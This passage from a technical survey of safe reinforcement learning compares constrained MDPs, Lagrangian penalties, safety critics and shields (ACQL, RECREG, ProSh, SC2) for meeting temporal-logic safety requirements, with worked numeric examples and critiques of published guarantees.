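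If the agent picks b with probability x, it reaches the target with probability 0.5 + 0.1x and becomes unsafe with probability 0.4x. The requirement allows x to be at most 0.25, so the best permitted policy picks b exactly one time in four and succeeds with probability 0.525. Now replace the requirement with a fixed weight λ on violations. The agent maximises

0.5 + 0.1x − 0.4λx = 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.4λ)x

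As in the two-action example of Massiani and colleagues, no fixed weight λ makes the right mixture the only best choice. The best choice is x = 1 when λ is below 0.25 and x = 0 when λ is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, every x is equally good.

Adjusting the weight can still work if the program saves the policies it produces along the way. As λ moves back and forth across 0.25, the program alternates between b and a, and choosing one of the saved policies at random at the start of each run gives about the right mixture. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever some policy meets the requirement, there is an optimal one that mixes just two fixed policies, typically one that is safer and one that is better at the task. It chooses between them at random at the start and follows the chosen one for the whole run.

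Because the agent may need an opening coin toss, a method that works for formulas without constraints does not carry over to constrained problems. Without constraints, Le and colleagues could reach an optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems with rising discount factors. With constraints, each discounted problem has a best policy that may choose at random but keeps no memory, and Wagner and colleagues give an example in which no such policy comes close to the optimum. A required probability of 1 is easier, because the agent then needs no opening toss.

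A designer also cannot translate the two formulas into average rewards separately, because in the construction of Le and colleagues, some runs that satisfy a formula earn nothing, and the constraint may force the agent into those runs. Wagner and colleagues fix this with a shared reward machine and extra actions that signal which routine the agent will follow. For small environments, they also offer an algorithm that needs no multiplier. It estimates the transition probabilities from data and solves the constrained problem on the estimated model as a linear programme.

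### How much data the limit requires

Wagner and colleagues also count the samples needed when both formulas have the form "visit these states again and again". With a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state, the number of samples per state and action is, up to logarithmic factors,

1/p + B/ε²

B is an upper limit on the average time the environment takes to settle into a set of states it never leaves. The number p is a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition inside such a set, and ε is the permitted error. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better. For B = 100, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000.

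The 1/p term arises because the learner has to discover which states it can keep returning to, and a single rare transition can determine that. The term appears even without a constraint. It disappears for tasks like φ, which require reaching a target while avoiding hazards, and B/ε² is then enough. Rare events still matter, because an environment that the agent leaves with probability p per step takes 1/p steps to settle, and B grows accordingly.

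This bound does not depend on a penalty for violations. In the earlier calculation, a penalty C multiplied the number of episodes by roughly C² once it dominated the noise. Here both quantities are probabilities, and the learner estimates each to within ε. However, the guarantee also lets the final policy exceed the limit by ε, so the reduction in episodes is smaller than it looks for a designer with strict requirements. An error of 0.1 is useless for a limit of 0.001, and with ε = 0.001 the second term becomes 100 million.

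If B and p are unknown, the learner can keep rerunning the algorithm as it collects more data, assuming B = N^(1/4) and ε = N^(−1/4) after N samples. Both the overshoot and the loss in success eventually shrink to zero. But if the true B is 100, the assumption doesn't hold until N = 100 million.

### The objection that the limit holds only on average

Shah and colleagues criticise constrained MDPs for limiting violations only in expectation, whereas a formula must be satisfied without exception. How serious this objection is depends on what the cost counts.

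If a run's total cost is 1 when it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the violation probability, and the criticism applies equally to satisfaction probability, the standard objective. If the cost counts every collision, the expected number of collisions is an upper bound on the probability of having at least one. For example, if runs average 0.05 collisions, at most one run in 20 has any. The cost limit of 25 that researchers usually set in Safety Gym gives no useful bound on this probability, because every run could include 25 violations.

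A bigger problem is that most work on constrained MDPs discounts the cost in the same way as the reward. The agent from the earlier example, which runs a 1 in 2,000 risk on every step forever, is certain to enter the hazard eventually. Yet its expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.048, so it meets a limit of 0.05.

Averages of graded scores can mislead too. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use average robustness to derive a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. A violating run scores at most 0 and no run scores more than some maximum U*, so the satisfaction probability is at least the average score divided by U*. With U* = 1, the bound is 0.1 for the policy compared earlier that never fails and 0.78 for the other policy.

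A designer who will not tolerate any violations can set d = 0. λ then rises after every batch that contains a violation and never falls. If the agent can avoid all risk, λ eventually grows large enough to make it do so, even if that means staying put at start 2. If some risk is unavoidable, λ grows without limit. λ is still small early in training, which may help explain why TRPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of 0, kept colliding in the tests of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

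The limit also applies only to the final policy, not to the hundreds of policies along the way. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to keep the satisfaction probability at a required level throughout training. The method switches between a policy that pursues reward and one that satisfies the constraint, and sets the probability of switching from the success rate of earlier trials. If the reward-seeking policy stays safe 60 per cent of the time and the other always does, the method could keep to a level of 0.9 by using the reward-seeking policy a quarter of the time. As that policy becomes safer, the method can use it more often. The method depends on having a policy that already satisfies the constraint at least as often as the designer requires.

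## Keeping safety out of the reward: safety critics and shields

A Lagrangian method tracks the cost separately from the task reward, but each policy update still subtracts λ times the cost from the task signal. Safety critics and shields never combine the two. They restrict which actions the agent may take, and the task reward is used only to rank the remaining actions.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL), by Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, keeps safety out of the reward when the goal is a temporal-logic formula. The method takes a safety condition from the formula's automaton, learns to predict whether an action will break it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward among those predicted to keep it.

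### Reading the condition from the automaton

ACQL derives a safety condition for each automaton state from the arrows that lead from it into a sink. The label on such an arrow describes an event that would break the formula, so the agent has to keep that label false. In the corridor automaton, q₀ and q₁ both have an arrow labelled "hazard" into the sink, so the condition in both states is "not hazard". For the formula ¬hazard U goal, the condition would apply only until the robot reached the goal, whereas most methods for constrained MDPs assume a constraint that stays the same throughout the task.

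The remaining arrows show how to make progress. In one example, the agent must reach goal 1 or goal 2 while avoiding a region, and then reach goal 3. At first the condition is to stay out of the region, and the targets are goals 1 and 2. Once the agent reaches either goal, the condition no longer applies and the target is goal 3. ACQL passes the current targets to the policy as an input.

### A critic for the worst moment

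At each step, the current safety condition has a robustness value, which is positive while the condition holds and negative while the agent breaks it. ACQL's safety critic predicts the lowest value this will take during the rest of the run, whereas a standard cost critic predicts the sum of future costs. A run that spends two steps in a forbidden region and one that spends fifty there both have a negative minimum, so both count as violations, as the formula requires.

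After each step, the program moves the critic's prediction towards

γ_c · min{c, next prediction} + (1 − γ_c) · c

With γ_c = 1, this is the smaller of the present value and the predicted future minimum. With a smaller γ_c, the present counts for more, and the critic detects only nearer violations. Suppose c is 1 on every safe step and −1 at an unavoidable violation n steps ahead. The prediction is then 1 − 2γ_cⁿ, which is positive once γ_cⁿ falls below one half. ACQL starts training with γ_c = 0.80, so in this example the critic misses any violation more than three steps away. The value later rises to 0.98, which extends the range to 34 steps. The convergence proof needs γ_c to approach 1, but Manganaris and colleagues found that they had to stop slightly below 1 to get accurate predictions. The limited range does no harm if the robot can still avoid a violation when it is 34 steps away.

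The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those with a positive safety prediction. If no action has a positive safety prediction, it takes the one with the highest. The threshold of 0 needs no per-task tuning, whereas a sensible limit on a sum of costs depends on how large the costs are.

However, the threshold applies to an expected minimum, so it can allow risky actions when outcomes are random. With c equal to 1 or −1, going left in the corridor has an expected minimum of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, so it passes. Any action passes if its risk of a violation is below one half. At start 1 in the earlier example, ACQL would therefore take the shortcut even with a risk of 0.1, although a safe route exists. The paper states that the final policy never incurs any cost if that is possible, but in a random environment this does not follow from a limit on an average. The problem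 matters less in physics simulators, where the same action in the same state usually has the same result.

### ACQL against a penalty of 1,000

Manganaris and colleagues tested five tasks on three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged ant. They trained each agent for 5 million steps, with five runs per setting, and evaluated each final policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. An episode succeeded if it satisfied the whole formula or, for the endless loop, completed one full round without a violation. The forbidden regions had no physical walls, so the robots could learn about them only through the specification.

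One of the two baselines, the Logical Options Framework (LOF), trains a separate policy for each goal, subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every step in violation, and uses a higher-level policy to choose between the goal policies. Each goal policy had its own 5 million training steps. The other baseline, CRM-RS, combines a reward machine with shaping and ends the episode when a constraint is violated. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three robots.

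| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94 | 96 | 0.4 |
| Two goals in any order | 97 | 90 | 21 |
| One goal, avoid a region | 93 | 8 | 3 |
| Avoid a region until goal 1, then goal 2 | 82 | 0 | 1 |
| Endless loop, avoid a region | 74 | 0 | 0 |

On the two tasks whose formulas had no safety part, LOF succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the robot, but on the three tasks with a safety part it succeeded in only 0 to 15 per cent. The number of goals cannot explain the drop, because LOF failed with one goal and a region to avoid but succeeded with two goals and nothing to avoid.

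This is strong evidence against a penalty of 1,000, but a smaller one might have done better, especially since large penalties make returns so noisy. Manganaris and colleagues took the value from LOF's own implementation and report no others. They conclude that the penalty did not reliably keep the robots out of the regions. The success rates alone can't confirm this, because a robot that avoided both the regions and the goal would also count as a failure.

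The comparison with CRM-RS is much weaker evidence about safety, because CRM-RS almost never reached two goals in order even with nothing to avoid. ACQL has an advantage here that is unrelated to constraints. After a run, it stores a copy with the robot's final position as the goal, so it can learn how to reach that position even if the run failed. When Manganaris and colleagues removed this relabelling, ACQL's average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

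### Why a separate cost was not enough

In another control experiment, they kept a separate safety critic but trained it to predict a discounted sum of costs. They tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and kept the best. On tasks with a safety part, the success rate was 4.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for the full method. (The main results give an average of 87.5 per cent for what appear to be the same tasks. The paper does not explain the difference, but the gap to 4.6 is large either way.)

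Taking the cost out of the reward therefore did not help much until the critic also had a suitable quantity to predict. Manganaris and colleagues argue that a sum is hard to learn because it depends on everything that happens later, whereas ACQL only has to decide whether the value at the worst moment is positive or negative. But in the full method, c also shows how close the robot is to breaking the condition, while the summed version gave a cost only when a violation occurred. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the minimum and how much from this graded signal.

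Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm.

ACQL does not guarantee safety during training, when one action in ten is chosen at random without using either critic. A shield, by contrast, is meant to apply from the first step.

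### What a shield needs to know

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. The shield is a small machine that a program builds before training from the safety part of the specification and an *abstraction* of the environment, a rough model of what can happen next. The abstraction needs no probabilities. It must include everything that could happen, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety.

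Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield works without that information.

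The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that the abstraction permits. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flowed out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 could drain away after the valve closed and before it could open again.

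Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk that no later behaviour could remove. If the shield acts before the agent chooses, the agent in effect faces a new MDP without the unsafe actions and can use an ordinary learning algorithm.

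### Why blocking enforces only the safety part

A run that violates a safety formula must at some step leave the set of states from which the agent can still stay safe, and the shield blocks that step. The formula F goal ("eventually reach the goal") has no bad prefixes. No single decision to wait violates it, so the shield has no step to block. A shield could block actions that put the goal permanently out of reach, but the robot would still need an incentive to move towards it.

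Adding a deadline makes reaching the goal a safety property. If the requirement is "reach the goal within 500 steps", a run that has not arrived after 500 steps has already failed. A shield can enforce this requirement if the agent can guarantee arrival in time. Some recent work, such as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), aims at shields that preserve liveness without a deadline.

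In the corridor, a shield of the original kind prevents the robot from doing its task. A correct abstraction must include the possibility that a move left takes the robot right. From cell 2, either move could therefore end in the hazard, so the shield blocks both. The robot waits forever, and its probability of satisfying the formula is 0 instead of 0.89. An infinite penalty would have the same effect. The shield must allow some risk for the robot to move.

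### A backup policy and a risk budget

*RECREG*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, describes a shield that accepts a limited risk. A task policy learns from the task reward while the backup policy, the maximally safe one described earlier, learns only to avoid violations. At each step t, the task policy proposes an action, and the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy forever. If the estimate is below a limit ε_t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

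The shield checks whether a rescue would still be possible after an action, regardless of how the task policy would then behave. Recovery RL, which RECREG builds on, instead evaluates each action by what the agent is likely to do next under its current combination of policies. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this blocks actions unnecessarily, because an unsafe task policy makes even harmless actions look dangerous.

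The limits ε_t divide a total risk budget ε among the steps. Dividing it equally is very cautious. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of 0.15 at start 2, where the only route has a risk of 0.1. Over 100 steps, each step gets a limit of 0.0015, so the agent never leaves. RECREG's experiments instead use a running budget, deducting only the immediate risk of each action and adjusting the rest to reflect that the run has survived so far. The agent then has the full 0.15 available at the beginning and can set out.

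According to the paper's main safety theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. The theorem appears to need a stronger condition. Let ε = 0.1, with limits of 0.05 on each of the first two steps and 0 afterwards. Suppose that every first action has a risk of 0.09, all of it immediate. The shield switches to the backup policy, and 9 per cent of runs fail. The other runs reach a state where the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.045, which the shield allows because it is within the limit. The total risk is then about 0.13, which exceeds ε. The backup policy's risk from the start adds to the risk that the limits allow, so a designer should subtract it from ε before setting the limits.

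Even a correct limit on risk does not reproduce the formula. In the two-start example with a risk of 0.01 on the shortcut, a limit of 0.05 lets the agent take the shortcut from start 1 but makes it stay at start 2, which is the opposite of what the formula requires. As with the penalty, no single limit works for both starts.

### Three levels of prior knowledge

RECREG can run with different amounts of knowledge about the environment. If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, the program computes the risks before training, and the shield works from the first step.

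If the probabilities are unknown, the program can estimate them by counting. A guarantee with high probability then requires a number of visits to every state–action pair on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, ε′ is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the first two factors alone come to 100 million. The visits include dangerous actions in dangerous places, so the agent may have to violate the constraint many times before the guarantee begins.

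The last option is to learn the risk directly with a safety critic. Like ACQL's critic, it estimates the worst value along the trajectory, but each step is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its prediction is the probability of a violation within H steps. The shield can compare this probability with the limit ε_t, which avoids the problem with ACQL's threshold in random environments. The guarantee holds only once the critic has converged.

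### RECREG's results

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in a set of small environments, with 10 runs each. It reached the required safety level in almost all of them, with most exceptions in the larger ones. They compared it with methods including Q-learning with a tuned penalty weight and three standard methods for constrained MDPs. The safety of these methods varied more, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. The comparison between ACQL and LOF did not include a tuned penalty.

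They also compared the version that is given the probabilities to ProbShield, an earlier shield that uses the same information. The table shows the average return and, in brackets, the measured probability of staying safe.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 (1.000) | 0.93 (0.978) |
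| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

RECREG earned more in all four. ProbShield lets the agent divide its risk among the possible next states, which allows better policies in theory but also gives the agent a much larger set of actions to learn from. In media streaming, part of RECREG's advantage may come from taking more risk than ProbShield. It ended slightly below the required level there, though within the margin of error.

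For larger problems, they combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent rescues divers with a submarine. One formula required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a deadline that takes an automaton with 31 states. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods and had a low violation rate. A second formula required the agent to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen, and surface only with a diver on board. Ordinary DreamerV3 also had few violations of this formula, since following it is nearly the same as playing well.

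### When the best policy has to mix actions

Limiting the risk of each action still means either blocking the action or permitting it outright. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which this is a mistake. The designer limits the expected cost to 0.5, and the best permitted policy earns 0.5 by taking a costly action half the time and a harmless one otherwise. A classic shield would block the costly action altogether.

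Their shield, ProSh, adjusts the probabilities of actions instead. The agent carries a cost budget as part of its state and assigns a share to every action it might take. If the average share exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.

This solves the earlier problem of the coin toss at start 2. Suppose that the limit on the violation probability is 0.05 and the agent wants to set out. The route needs a share of 0.1 and staying put needs 0, so the shield adds staying put with probability

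(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.1 − 0) = 0.5

The new budget stores the result of the coin toss, which the agent needs to remember. If the result is to go, the budget is 0.1, enough for the whole route. If the result is to stay, the budget is 0, and the shield never lets the agent set out later.

ProSh needs no model of the environment, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that it can reach the best permitted reward only in deterministic environments. When an action can lead to several states, the agent would also have to decide how to divide the budget among them, and they leave this to future work.

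The ProSh paper compares its method with five others on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. On two tasks that limit a running robot's speed, ProSh kept its cost within the limit throughout training. In a task where a simple robot drives to a goal around hazards, its average cost was much lower than that of most other methods, but two standard methods that broke the limit earned more reward. The only method that was clearly safe there, PPO-Saute, earned almost no reward. On one of the running tasks, however, PPO-Saute was safe and earned the most reward, so safety does not always reduce reward. The limits in these tests were expected costs of 5 or 10, and meeting them, like meeting the usual Safety Gym limit of 25, shows little about whether a policy satisfies G ¬hazard.

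*SC2* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends this approach to formulas that contain probabilities. One test formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent always remains in states from which it can stay safe for ever with probability at least 0.6. States below 0.6 might be those where a human operator should take over.

The agent's state now includes a promised probability for each part of the formula, and the shield removes every distribution over actions that would fail to meet one. In Wagner and colleagues' example, action a is always safe, action b stays safe with probability 0.6, and the required probability is 0.9. Taking b with probability 0.25 and a otherwise gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the shield removes any distribution that takes b more often. The best permitted mixture remains available, whereas blocking b would rule it out.

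SC2 is provably safe during training, and its best policy earns as much as any safe policy can, even when the environment is random. But the program needs the transition probabilities to check the promises. The experiments cover four small environments and include no competing methods, so they show that SC2 is workable but not that it is better than other methods. The largest environment, a Pac-Man game, had more than 100,000 states even though the shield's model ignored the coins the agent collects.

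### Errors in the safety critic

A learned shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its estimates. For ProSh, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), where Δ is the largest error of the cost critic and γ_c is here the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, the excess can reach 2. A designer with a limit of 10 might accept this, but it makes a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability meaningless.

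Choosing the highest reward among the actions that pass makes the critic's errors worse. Suppose ten dangerous shortcuts all yield more reward than any safe action, and the critic wrongly passes each one independently with probability 0.05. The probability that at least one passes is 0.40, and the agent then takes a dangerous shortcut. To counter this, ACQL trains two safety networks and uses the lower of their predictions. Using the lower prediction also blocks more harmless actions, and the agent may never discover this because it seldom tries them.

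A separate critic does not need a large penalty C, so its data are less noisy than heavily penalised returns. But like a penalty, it gives the agent no information about a rare violation until one has happened. Only prior knowledge, such as the abstraction of the water tank, lets the agent avoid a hazard it has not yet encountered.

### A policy that depends on its shield

When a shield replaces an action, the training program must still assign a reward to the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. The program can give the proposed action a negative reward, which brings back a penalty, although the agent receives it without violating anything. Or it can give the proposed action the same reward as the replacement. The agent then has no reason to change, so a tank controller could keep proposing to open the valve at 95 litres indefinitely. They conclude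 that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even the negative reward does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

Goodall and Belardinelli also point out that a learned shield may let through a dangerous, high-reward action early in training. The task policy then gives that action a high value and keeps proposing it after the shield has learned to block it. RECREG therefore sets the value of every blocked proposal to 0. This steers the task policy toward permitted actions only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence proof assumes. Media streaming, where the agent loses 1 whenever its buffer is empty, does not fit that assumption unless the program first shifts the rewards. Without the shift, a blocked action valued at 0 would rank above a permitted one valued at −20, so the task policy would keep proposing the blocked action and the shield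 would have to choose the action instead.
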